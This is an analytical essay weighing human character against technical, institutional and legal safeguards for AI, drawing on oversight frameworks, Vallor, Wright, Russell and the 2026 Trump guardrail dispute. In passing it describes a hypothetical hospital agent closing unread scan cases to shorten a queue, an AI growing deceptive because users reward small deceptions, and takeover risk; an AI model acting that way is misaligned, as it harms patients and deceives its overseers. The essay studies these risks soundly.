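# Human judgement and character as a safeguard against AI risk

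## What the question means

Some people argue that the best safeguard against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is the judgement and character of those who use, supervise, build and govern it. On this view, wise, empathetic and self-controlled people will notice when something goes wrong and stop it. Critics reply that good people are not enough, and that protection has to come from engineering, institutions and law.

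A hospital case shows what the two sides disagree about. A patient comes to an emergency department with a sudden headache, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head. An AI tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a low probability of bleeding in the brain. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, must accept or reject this result. Wrongly accepting it leaves a bleed untreated, while wrongly rejecting it may lead to unnecessary treatment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a case much like this one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to work out what supervising an AI system involves.

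Suppose she notices that the patient's speech is slurred, distrusts the low score and overrides it. She is exercising human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system, with the power to correct, override or stop it, to make harm rarer or milder. The power matters as much as the monitoring. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. This example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper warns more generally that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

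In the last part of the definition, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a person who is present but changes nothing has not achieved oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to make AI decision systems sound safe. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing".

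### The usual forms of oversight

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, which is usually called having a human in the loop. The Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026) gives the example of a benefits office where AI extracts the data from an application, checks it against other records and drafts a decision, which an employee then validates and signs. A person can also watch a system that acts by itself and intervene when something looks wrong, which is usually called having a human on the loop. For example, a bank's software blocks suspicious payments, and an analyst reviews the blocks and reverses some. Or a person can decide whether an organisation uses the system at all, for what purposes and within which limits. A hospital committee does this when it restricts the scan tool to certain groups of patients, and so does a manager who suspends the tool. The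 European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) call this human-in-command.

All of these forms of oversight have drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy caseload people begin to approve decisions without really checking them. Watching depends on people staying alert, and their attention fades. Control from above can handle any volume of decisions, but the people exercising it learn late about harm to individuals. The same work recommends combining the forms according to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

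"In the loop" and "on the loop" are vague expressions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace them with a causal question about what happens if the person does nothing. The radiologist is a gate if no report leaves the department while she is at lunch, and a switch if reports go out unless she stops them. An influential scale of automation from 2000 put these two arrangements on adjacent levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto. This placement implies that the second is only slightly more automatic, but Baum and Laux think the person's role is different in kind.

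Baum and Laux distinguish overseeing a system from approving its decisions. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. Somebody who has to click "approve" on every case is a component of the process, and if she clicks without thinking, she oversees nothing. They are right that a mandatory signature proves only that someone signed. This is no reason to remove approvers, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, and often nobody else is available to do the overseeing.

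A switch only helps if someone has time to use it. A driver cannot veto a self-driving car's emergency braking, because it is over before she can react. But she may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Baum and Laux count this as a separate, anticipatory kind of control, provided she can observe how the car behaves and revise the setting.

### Safeguards other than character

The radiologist and technical safety measures can both protect the patient. Technical safety measures are protections built into or around an AI system, such as safety training, testing, access limits, isolation and automatic monitoring. The scan tool might stop automatically when it receives a kind of image it wasn't designed to read. Separate software might compare the tool's results with later diagnoses and send an alert when the tool has probably missed something.

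Institutional safeguards are laws, audits, liability, separated powers and organisational procedures that bind people whatever their character. A hospital can require a senior radiologist to audit a sample of diagnoses every month, and the law can entitle an injured patient to compensation. Both apply to lazy and conscientious radiologists alike.

The categories partly overlap. An audit is an institutional safeguard, but it is carried out by a person, who may do it well or badly. Human oversight can also be an institutional requirement, as it is for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The question about character is therefore what people working within these arrangements contribute beyond what the arrangements require of them.

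Character means a person's stable dispositions to notice, feel, judge and act well, and in this debate it mainly covers wisdom, empathy and self-control. The radiologist needs some wisdom to see that slurred speech should count for more than a reassuring number. Empathy keeps her thinking about the patient when forty other scans are waiting, and self-control stops her from clicking "accept" just because her shift ends in five minutes. These dispositions must be stable, so being careful for one night is not enough to make her a careful doctor.

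Skill is different from character. Recognising a faint bleed on a scan takes years of training, and a kind and honest person without that training will miss it. Gaube and colleagues group knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour as human factors, which makes sense for someone designing an oversight system. Assessing the role of character requires separating them, because otherwise the benefits of medical training would be credited to character.

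### Whose character, and against which harm

Writers who recommend better people do not always say which people. At least four are worth telling apart.

The user works with an AI system to do her own job. The overseer is a person assigned the task of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues insist that overseers be explicitly assigned and trained. In their hospital, the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual decline of a system's accuracy over time. They also point out that one person can fill two of these roles. The radiologist at the start is a user, but she also oversees the tool when she overrides it and reports the error.

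With chatbots, there is almost no distinction between user and overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how much of the oversight of generative AI now falls to ordinary users, because the companies disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that people check the answers. Nobody selected or trained these users for the work.

The developer builds the system and, long before any patient arrives, chooses which scans to train it on, which to discard and how confident it must be before it marks a region. A bad choice affects every hospital that buys the tool, whereas the radiologist's lapse affects one patient. The political leader never sees a scan but helps decide which tools the law permits, what proof of safety a developer must supply and who pays when a patient is harmed.

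The same virtue requires different conduct from radiologists, developers and presidents. For a radiologist, self-control may mean taking another two minutes over a scan. For a developer, it may mean holding back a product while a competitor sells one, which is much harder and done under much stronger pressure. We could therefore infer little about developers or presidents from evidence that radiologists can learn to slow down.

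The harms are also of three kinds. The plainest is deliberate misuse, as when a clinic owner adjusts the scan tool to find disease everywhere so that he can bill for the treatment. The second is misplaced reliance on a faulty output, which needs no bad intention. Harm results when the tool gives a wrong score and the radiologist believes it. The third is a system acting in ways nobody intended. A tool that only produces scores has little scope for this, but an AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks by itself, has plenty. For example, a hospital might set an agent to shorten the queue of unread scans, and the agent might close all the low-probability cases before a doctor has looked at them.

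This division follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence written to inform governments. The report covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under malfunctions it treats unreliable systems separately from loss of control. This section omits systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, because they arise from many people using AI at once, and there is no particular output that a wise overseer could have refused.

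Character affects these harms in different ways. Someone who intends to misuse an AI would not do so if they had better character. The radiologist who trusts a wrong score may already have excellent character and lack only time or information. Everyone involved with the agent may have meant well and paid attention until it started closing cases.

### Three claims and a test

People who say that character is the best safeguard may be making any of three claims, and they often move between them without notice.

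The substitution claim is that good enough human character makes technical and institutional safeguards unnecessary. The priority claim is that cultivating character should get effort before other safeguards do, but does not replace them. The complement claim is that character and other safeguards need each other to work, or at least work better together.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, show how easily the claims can be mixed together. They want schools, professional training and adult education to cultivate oversight as a human capacity, a form of practical wisdom that includes ethical discernment and reflective self-control. They make the complement claim when they write that tools for making AI transparent lead to meaningful oversight only when reflective people use them. They make the priority claim, or something close to it, when they call reliance on regulation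 and technical auditing "costly and unsustainable" and human capacity the more durable and economical foundation. They do not go as far as the substitution claim, since they say that governance cannot depend *solely* on rules and audits, and they want human capacity and technical infrastructure to develop in parallel. They describe the paper as conceptual, and it offers no measurements, so it cannot settle whether these claims are true.

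Different evidence counts against each claim. The priority claim is about where the next year of work or the next million euros should go, so judging it requires comparing costs and results. The strong version of the complement claim is that neither side works at all without the other. One counterexample is enough to refute this, such as a scan tool that halts on unsuitable images, which protects even a careless doctor's patients. The weak version, that each works better with the other, is hard to deny, but it is informative only if it specifies how much better and for which safeguard.

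The substitution claim can be tested by supposing that a technical or institutional measure is removed and the people involved are as good as people get, then asking whether the risk stays as low as it was with the measure in place. The assumption about people deliberately favours the claim, so if the risk still rises, the claim fails for that measure. If the risk stays low, the claim has passed only for people that good, and real institutions, such as hospitals, have to rely on the people they can hire.

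In the radiologist's case, the question is whether she would catch the AI tool's wrong scores without the software that flags likely misses or the senior colleague's audit, if she were as attentive, humble and patient as anyone has ever been.

She would catch some of them. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented content, in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of these, and doctor and system together made fewer errors overall. But an experiment on breast scans suggests that doctors can miss a large share of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct,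 which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. The study is limited as evidence here because the researchers simulated the AI system, made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and measured experience rather than character. A radiologist with unusual self-control might have resisted the AI's errors better than the experienced radiologists did, but nobody should assume that she would have resisted them every time.

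Drift is a harder problem for her, and virtue can't solve it. Suppose the tool used to miss one bleed in a hundred and now misses three. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has almost no chance of noticing, because the change is visible only in the totals. A very good doctor might suspect drift, start keeping records and ask her colleagues to pool theirs, but then she has rebuilt the audit that the test took away. So without the audit, the risk of misplaced reliance on this tool does not stay as low.

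The same test can give the opposite result for a different harm. Suppose the audit exists to catch radiologists who order needless scans for money. A radiologist who is as good as people get would not do that, so an audit of her work would find no such scans.

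## The argument for relying on human character

An honest radiologist needs no audit to stop her from ordering needless scans. People who put their trust in character hope that the same holds for AI in general, so that better people would mean far less harm to guard against. Philosophers, medical researchers, a journalist and a president have each defended part of this idea. Put together, their reasons make an argument with five premises:

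1. The harm AI does depends on the purposes and choices of people.
2. Wise, empathetic and self-controlled people would notice this harm and stop it.
3. Enough people can develop these capacities, and soon enough.
4. If enough individuals have them, the overall outcome is safe.
5. Rules and technical measures cannot do the job instead, because they lag behind the technology, cannot foresee every case and depend on people anyway.

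If all five claims are true, the best protection against harmful AI is better people. The first four would show that good enough people keep everyone safe, and the fifth would show that nothing else could. The fifth is necessary because if engineers could build systems that harmed nobody, no matter who used them, we would not have to wait for people to improve.

### Human purposes behind the harm

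The idea that technology is only as good as the people who control it is much older than AI. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* in reply to a hopeful book about science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell argued that science lets the powerful carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. He thought these purposes were mainly evil in his time, and concluded that science was doing harm.

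Russell compared the danger to overeating in dogs. Wolves have trouble finding food, so they need a very insistent hunger. Dogs inherit this hunger and overeat when food is easy to get. In the same way, he thought, people's instincts for power and rivalry became far more dangerous once industry gave people the means to act on them.

Xie and Cullen make the same point about AI, writing that technology has no moral direction of its own and amplifies human purposes. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who works on technology and virtue, goes further in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). She writes that "the call is coming from inside the house" (quoted in a review in the magazine Comment), meaning that AI can devalue people only because we had already done so ourselves, for example by treating care and good judgement as expenses to cut.

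This premise is most convincing for deliberate misuse, such as the clinic owner who adjusts a scan tool to find disease everywhere. It is less convincing for the AI agent that shortens a queue by closing cases no doctor has read, because nobody wanted that to happen. A defender can correctly reply that somebody chose the agent's goal and let it act alone. But this reply weakens the premise, because it traces the harm to people's choices rather than their purposes, and a well-meaning person can make such a choice without foreseeing the result.

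How much this matters depends on how far AI systems can act by themselves, and defenders of character disagree about this. Vallor regards talk of a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as a distraction, and she wrote in 2024 that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag". That description is much less accurate now. The journalist Robert Wright discussed his June 2026 book, *The God Test*, on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). He points out that AI has since proved theorems that had defeated every human mathematician and has far exceeded people at finding security flaws. He says he used to dismiss the idea of an AI takeover and now finds it hard to rule out completely.

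Wright nevertheless traces the danger back to people. Companies want AI that can work autonomously, and so do customers looking for an assistant. A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor describes a further mechanism. Companies competing for users train their systems to have the traits users prefer, and users do not reliably prefer honesty. We expect friends, therapists and lawyers to be less than fully honest at times, and AI systems increasingly fill these roles. If Wright is correct, an AI could become deceptive without any developer intending it, because millions of people rewarded it for small deceptions. This is probably the best defence of the first premise, since it covers unintended harm as well as misuse, although none of those users could have foreseen the result.

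### Why good people might notice more

Vallor argues for relying on wisdom because new technology keeps producing situations nobody has met before. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she calls this "acute technosocial opacity". The effects of one new technology are hard to foresee, and they become harder to foresee once people combine it with others. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she infers that a moral theory that tells us to choose the best consequences gives little guidance when we cannot predict them. Fixed moral rules do not help much either, because people made them with other situations in mind. She concludes that we need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and choose well where no rule settles it.

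Suppose the hospital has instructions for when to trust a low score from the scan tool, but their author didn't anticipate a patient whose speech begins to slur while she waits. A radiologist with practical wisdom sees that the instructions no longer fit the case.

Vallor lists twelve virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom. She calls them "technomoral" because technology shapes what practising them involves. The reviewer finds the list looser than the traditional ones because flexibility and perspective could be features of any virtue, whereas honesty and courage concern particular goods and evils. The reviewer also suggests adding discretion about what we share, now that anyone with a phone can publish a photograph to the world, and resolve in keeping one's moral outlook among people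 who hold very different ones.

Courage may be the most important virtue on Vallor's list for safety. Wisdom, empathy and self-control help someone notice that a system is causing harm, but stopping it can mean telling a manager that an expensive purchase was a mistake. A perceptive, kind and patient employee may still be too frightened to do that. The second premise therefore depends on more virtues than its wording suggests.

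Wright has a different reason for thinking that character affects what people notice. The psychologist Steven Pinker wants to teach people to spot and correct fallacies. According to Bayesian Investor, Wright replies that people need little help spotting fallacies when they want to find them, and that most of the harm comes from desires that blind us, such as the tribal instinct to judge adversaries and allies by different standards. If this is right, a clever overseer who wants a project to succeed may be better at explaining away the warning signs.

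Wright's remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else, without necessarily feeling their pain or agreeing with them. He cites Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, who criticised President Trump for not rebuking Beijing over its heavy-handed behaviour in territorial disputes. Wright thinks the Chinese would have laughed at such a rebuke, given recent American military action in Venezuela and Iran. He concludes only that an American negotiator has to know how his words will sound, not that China is right.

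This matters for AI because the two countries are racing to develop it. Many influential Americans, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believe that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. Wright thinks they have not examined their assumption that China wants to impose its system of government on everyone else. He also fears that in the last stage of such a race, if both sides believe the winner will dominate the world, the side that is slightly behind will have a reason to attack first, and both have nuclear weapons. Cognitive empathy would protect us by changing what political leaders decide, long before anyone has to catch an AI's faulty outputs.

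But a person can understand others without wishing them well, as a skilled fraudster does. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* that Wright first grasped how powerful AI had become in 2023, when he gave GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. The model answered "schadenfreude", which convinced him that it could take another person's perspective. That answer does not show that GPT-4 is safe, so Vallor seems right to list care separately from empathy.

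Russell adds an argument that kindness can improve judgement. People who feel an impulse to injure others, he writes, persuade themselves that it is in their interest to do so. Kindly people avoid this mistake and often do better even by selfish standards. His example is a group of early Quaker shopkeepers who refused to haggle because they thought it a lie to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found fixed prices so convenient that the shopkeepers grew rich. Any competitor could have adopted the policy out of self-interest, but none was shrewd enough to do so. Russell admits that he has forgotten where he read this, so the story illustrates his argument but doesn't prove it. Similarly, an AI company might test its products thoroughly out of conscience and then find that customers prefer products they can trust. It would gain this advantage only if customers could tell the difference.

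### Cultivating character in time

Relying on human character works only if people can acquire the virtues. The main reason for optimism is that very different cultures have described similar ways of acquiring them. Vallor finds seven elements of moral self-cultivation in the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions, even though these traditions disagree about the good life and their heroes would find much to criticise in one another.

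The first is moral habituation, which means becoming honest or patient by repeatedly acting that way. Relational understanding means seeing oneself as a person with particular ties to others, such as a doctor with patients. Reflective self-examination means checking one's own conduct and motives, and intentional self-direction means deciding to improve them. Vallor then lists perceptual attention to moral salience, which means noticing the morally important features of a situation, and prudential judgement about what to do in response. The last element is the appropriate extension of moral concern, which means caring about the right people to the right degree, including people one will never meet.

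Xie and Cullen want schools and employers to do much of this work. They use the term "well-being efficacy" for the capacity to keep one's agency and ethical clarity while circumstances change. It includes awareness of one's own thinking, vigilance about sources of information, attention to long-term consequences and a sense of shared responsibility. They also think we must learn to restrain some of our demands on AI, because we bring our fears and desires to it and some of what we ask for is harmful.

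In practice, pupils would learn to question the credibility, context and motive of what they read. Trainee doctors, teachers and public officials would work through and debate realistic scenarios, and adults would refresh their skills as the technology changed. Xie and Cullen concede that few existing programmes teach oversight explicitly, but see critical thinking, media literacy and ethics courses as good places to start. Experiments would need to test whether such teaching makes people act better under pressure.

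Wright recommends mindfulness meditation, though he says it is not the only path. He says it has helped him see his motives more clearly and overcome some of his biases. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor has meditated for about twenty years without clear examples of the insights Wright describes, but reports becoming better at noticing and moderating tribal motives. These are self-assessments by two people who chose to meditate, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a defence ministry sent its staff on a meditation retreat.

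AI may also make virtue harder to learn. Vallor writes in *The AI Mirror* that we acquire virtues by doing, so if automated reasoning leaves us with fewer decisions to make, we get less practice in moral and political judgement. She calls the result "moral deskilling", where deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A hospital manager who lets software decide every request for leave, for example, gets no practice in weighing an employee's need to care for a sick child against the needs of a busy ward. Vallor treats this as a reason to protect such practice, which seems sensible. It also means that a society that adopts AI widely may be weakening the judgement it relies on to keep AI safe.

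Russell also argued that only kindness can save the world, and that even if we knew how to produce it, we would not do so unless we were already kind. He imagined that physiologists had discovered a substance that makes people benevolent. A secret society of them could create a golden age by kidnapping all the world's rulers on a single day and injecting them with it. But the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, since otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits with ferocity.

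The same problem arises for moral education, because a government has to pay for it and somebody has to write the curriculum. A government that wanted obedient citizens would teach obedience instead. But Russell's dilemma is too strict, since people do not have to be perfectly kind to want their children to be kinder. A moderately decent government can pay for schooling that makes the next generation slightly better, and that generation can do the same for its children.

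This process is slow, though, and the premise requires people to improve soon enough. A child who starts school in 2026 will not qualify as a radiologist until the early 2050s. Training people already in their jobs is quicker, but it has less time to change habits that took decades to form.

Vallor wants a virtue ethic that people across the globe can share, because problems such as climate change and new pathogens require global cooperation. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this is achievable, because people learn virtue from admired examples within a community that trusts them, and industry, migration and new media have been breaking up such communities for generations. Earlier attempts to unite humanity around shared principles, from the Muslim Ummah to the Marxist workers' movement, have long competed without any succeeding. The reviewer thinks a shared vocabulary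 for discussing virtue is a more realistic aim. This would help people from different countries argue about AI, but it would not give them the same habits.

It is also unclear how many people are "enough". Wright told Lichtenberg that salvation would come from "lots of people, including influential people" learning to see beyond their own perspective. If influential people matter most, far fewer people need to be taught, but success then depends on reaching those who may be least inclined to learn.

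### From good individuals to a safe outcome

The fourth premise seems almost obvious. If harm comes from what people do, and enough people do the right thing, there should be little harm. Xie and Cullen support it by arguing that no central authority can examine every decision AI systems make, so the ability to recognise trouble should spread throughout society. A nurse, a patient and a software tester know different things, so each may see a problem the others miss.

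Wright sees agreement between countries as the main benefit. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would cross borders, and so would a hacking program that copied itself from one data centre to another. No country can protect itself from such dangers by national policy alone, so countries would have to cooperate. This would be easier if their citizens and leaders were less quick to assume that their own side is right.

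But people who are kind in private can still do harm together. Russell held that modern organisation restrains people's private passions while giving communities more power to act on their collective ones, chiefly hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. He thought pure selfishness did less damage than what people call public spirit. He compared citizens of rival nations to football spectators, who grow enthusiastic for their own side and seldom know what they are supporting. A generous and loyal engineer might work all night to help her country win an AI race that puts everyone in danger. Wright's focus on tribalism therefore addresses this problem better than a general call for kindness. Even without tribal feeling, competition might push well-meaning people towards a result that none of them wants.

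### The case against relying on rules

Xie and Cullen argue that rules need constant revision as the technology changes, whereas a person who has learnt to ask who made a claim and why can do so with any system. They have a point, because a checklist written for software that ranks job applicants may be useless for an agent that interviews them. But some rules, such as a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause, stay useful because they do not have to mention any particular technology.

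The second reason, which comes from Vallor's point about opacity, is that no rule-maker can foresee every case. Engineers can't either, and they can test a system only in situations they have thought of. Somebody will therefore always have to judge some cases, but this doesn't show that rules are useless in the many cases people can foresee.

Finally, rules and tools depend on the people who apply them. Xie and Cullen's examples include model cards, documents that describe an AI model and its limits, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A model card protects nobody if its readers skip the part about limits, and red teaming finds little if the testers do not think critically. Russell had earlier observed that reformers imagine people like themselves will administer their reform, but "a reform, once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen". The same applies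 to AI laws, since most of the experts who draft them will not be the officials who enforce them.

Russell's observation also applies to moral education, which average teachers would have to deliver to average pupils. Even if rules work badly without good people, it does not follow that good people are safe without rules. The last part of the fifth premise therefore supports the complement claim. The substitution claim has to rest on the first four premises, especially the step from good individuals to a safe outcome.

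### What the writers want besides character

Hardly anyone who praises character proposes to do without other safeguards. Even Xie and Cullen, who lean towards the priority claim, say only that investing in education reduces dependence on external auditing.

Vallor is best read as holding the complement claim. In *The AI Mirror* she accepts a place for AI if its objectives and outputs are transparent and open to challenge, its benefits and risks are justly distributed, and its environmental footprint is justifiable. Individual virtue cannot meet these conditions, because engineers would have to make the systems transparent and some institution would have to hear the challenges.

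The reviewer in Comment complains that Vallor's conditions are too vague to apply and that no powerful current system meets them. The reviewer compares the conditions to saying that a war is just if it kills nobody. This criticism of the general formula is fair, since the formula would give little help to a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a scan tool. But Vallor also offers a usable distinction between AI that supports human care and AI that replaces it. Her example of the first is a system that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors and leaves the conversation to the counsellors.

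Pope Leo XIV also supports the complement claim. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) of May 2026, he holds that invoking ethics is not enough and asks for law and independent oversight, though one might have expected a pope to trust moral appeals more than most writers do.

Russell argues that only kindliness can save the world, but he does not expect people to become kind. His "only solid hope" is a world government, which he thinks one group, perhaps the United States, would have to impose by force. He expects it to be cruel at first, but thinks its rulers would grow less tyrannical once they felt secure, and that more democracy might follow. He therefore expects better behaviour to develop only after the government is in place. He then wonders whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. His argument supports the claim that science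 without kindliness is dangerous, but not the hope that kindliness will make government unnecessary.

### Wright's remedies and the charge of simplicity

Wright also wants institutions, and he has to explain how better people would create them. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026), a short review of the book, calls it intriguing but unconvincing. It lists the book's remedies as cognitive empathy, resistance to tribalism and a true global community, calls them "overly simplistic", and warns that readers who want concrete solutions will be disappointed.

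Wright could answer that he asks for more than this. In his conversation with Rozenshtein, he argues for slowing AI down and for treating the delay that regulation causes as an advantage. He favours "global governance" over "world government" because he fears that a single central authority could become a tyranny with no rivals to resist it. He would keep international institutions as decentralised as possible and go no further than the technology makes necessary. He also wants countries to be able to verify that others are not developing certain kinds of AI, which he expects to be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons.

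Wright could also say that a remedy can be simple to describe and very hard to carry out. When Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor interviewing him, doubted that Washington would change its attitude to China, Wright agreed that the challenge was that big. He thinks governments will not sign treaties while each side sees only its own point of view. On this account, meditation belongs in a book about geopolitics because it is one way to produce people who could negotiate.

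The complaint is still partly right after these answers, because Wright does not explain how calmer individuals would bring about a signed agreement. Rozenshtein pressed him on this, saying that even the fiercest opponents of China would like to cooperate if they could, so we need to know which institutions would make cooperation between rivals possible. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, a sympathetic reader, also wanted more detail about policy, and doubted that in normal times enough people could have a change of heart before a catastrophe. In his interview with Lichtenberg, Wright attacked Anthropic for calling for global coordination without a plan. His readers could make a milder version of that complaint about him, though he doesn't have a large company's resources.

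Wright's signs of progress do not fit his argument especially well either. He told Lichtenberg that he took hope from a renewed dialogue between the United States and China on AI safety, and from the Trump administration's decision to review powerful AI models after mocking the idea under President Biden. Neither government had obviously become more enlightened. Fear and self-interest could explain both changes, and Wright writes in the book that "shared trepidation" can foster cooperation. He accepts that tense rivals can make some deals, but he thinks a few separate deals will not be enough. Lasting safety, in his view, also needs "organic transparency", his term for the knowledge of another country that comes from constant, friendly dealings with it. That may be true, but then cognitive empathy strengthens agreements that hostile governments can begin without it.

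### A strong and smart president

Donald Trump came closest to defending the substitution claim in public. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Two days later Trump replied on social media that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already has one (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). The Associated Press, in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), took him to mean that he is himself a sufficient guardrail.

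Trump's version calls for strength and intelligence, which are not the virtues that Vallor or Wright recommend. It leaves out empathy and self-control, and it doesn't suggest that other people should improve. Because only one person needs the right qualities, it avoids the problem of educating millions, but nothing limits the damage if that person makes a mistake.

But Trump does not rely on personal qualities alone. Scripps News reports that in the same series of posts he wrote that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. He also claimed that his administration had stopped people in the industry from doing bad things, and The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him naming Amodei as an example. These powers come from laws that officials and courts have to enforce. Without them, an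 equally strong and smart president could ask a company to withdraw a dangerous model but could not force it to. Trump's position is therefore narrower than the substitution claim. He thinks that a capable president with the existing powers makes *new* safeguards unnecessary.

There are reasons to be cautious about new rules. Trump argued that they would help China, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic suggests that Vance was worried that large firms would win better terms than their competitors. Rules that the largest companies helped to write might protect those companies better than they protect the public. But this is a reason to write the rules carefully, and it has nothing to do with the president's intelligence.

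Others who responded to the dispute asked for measures that would bind the companies whoever was in office. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wants companies to have stronger incentives to prevent harm. Wright thinks national governments need to govern AI, but warns against giving the executive branch too much control over such a powerful technology. Even someone who admires Trump's judgement has reason to share this worry, because the next president will inherit the same powers and may not be strong or smart.

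## What an overseer needs in order to prevent harm

To prevent harm from AI, a person of good character also has to find out that the harm is coming and have some means of stopping it. The second premise, that wise, empathetic and self-controlled people would notice the harm AI does and stop it, therefore holds only if those people have both the information and the means.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer needs four things to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. Someone overseeing a music recommender needs much less of each than someone overseeing an insulin pump.

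### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give control but change nothing, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Ofqual's advisory group lacked causal power over the grading algorithm, and wiser members would not have given it that power.

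Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She may also need to know about social or cultural norms to recognize some risks. Suppose a radiologist wants to protect her patient and has the authority to override a scan tool, but her screen does not show that the tool received a blurred image. She accepts the tool's score and sends the patient home with an undetected bleed.

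Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues define it, means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. This is broader than the virtue of self-control, because even the most virtuous person lacks it when she is severely short of sleep, having a seizure, or doing a job so uneventful that nobody could keep their mind on it. An overseer who lacks only this condition may mean well and have a warning on her screen and a working stop button, but still fail to prevent harm because she has fallen asleep.

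An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests suitable weight. She may lack them because she is lazy, has a conflicting interest or is malicious. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He meets the other three conditions, which makes him more dangerous than an overseer who cannot change anything. Weighing other people's interests matters too, because an overseer who halted a hospital's scan tool at every slight doubt would prevent some wrong scores but delay many urgent diagnoses.

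Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if a company gives its overseer no working controls, she is not morally responsible for the harm she fails to prevent, whatever her contract says. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can still shift the blame for failures from designers to overseers.

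### How much of this is character

Self-control and fitting intentions belong to the person, while causal power and epistemic access depend largely on the system and the organisation. This suggests character can supply about half of what an overseer needs, though the division is rough because the organisation also affects the person's self-control and intentions.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and conscientiousness is the only one they describe as a character trait. Conscientious people are self-disciplined and orderly, make plans and follow them, and respect social norms. Sterz and colleagues expect this trait to help with every condition except causal power. For example, it can help with epistemic access because a conscientious person keeps checking. They consider these links reasonable to expect, but say many still need empirical research.

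Wisdom and empathy can help an overseer notice harm, but they are not on the list of what she needs to prevent it. Neither can help her detect a fault that leaves no trace in what she sees.

An employer can undermine a well-meaning overseer through several of the other factors. Suppose a recruitment manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also check that the AI ranking them is fair. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions can make them more careful, but an overseer who has to file a report only when she overrides the system may let doubtful outputs through. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

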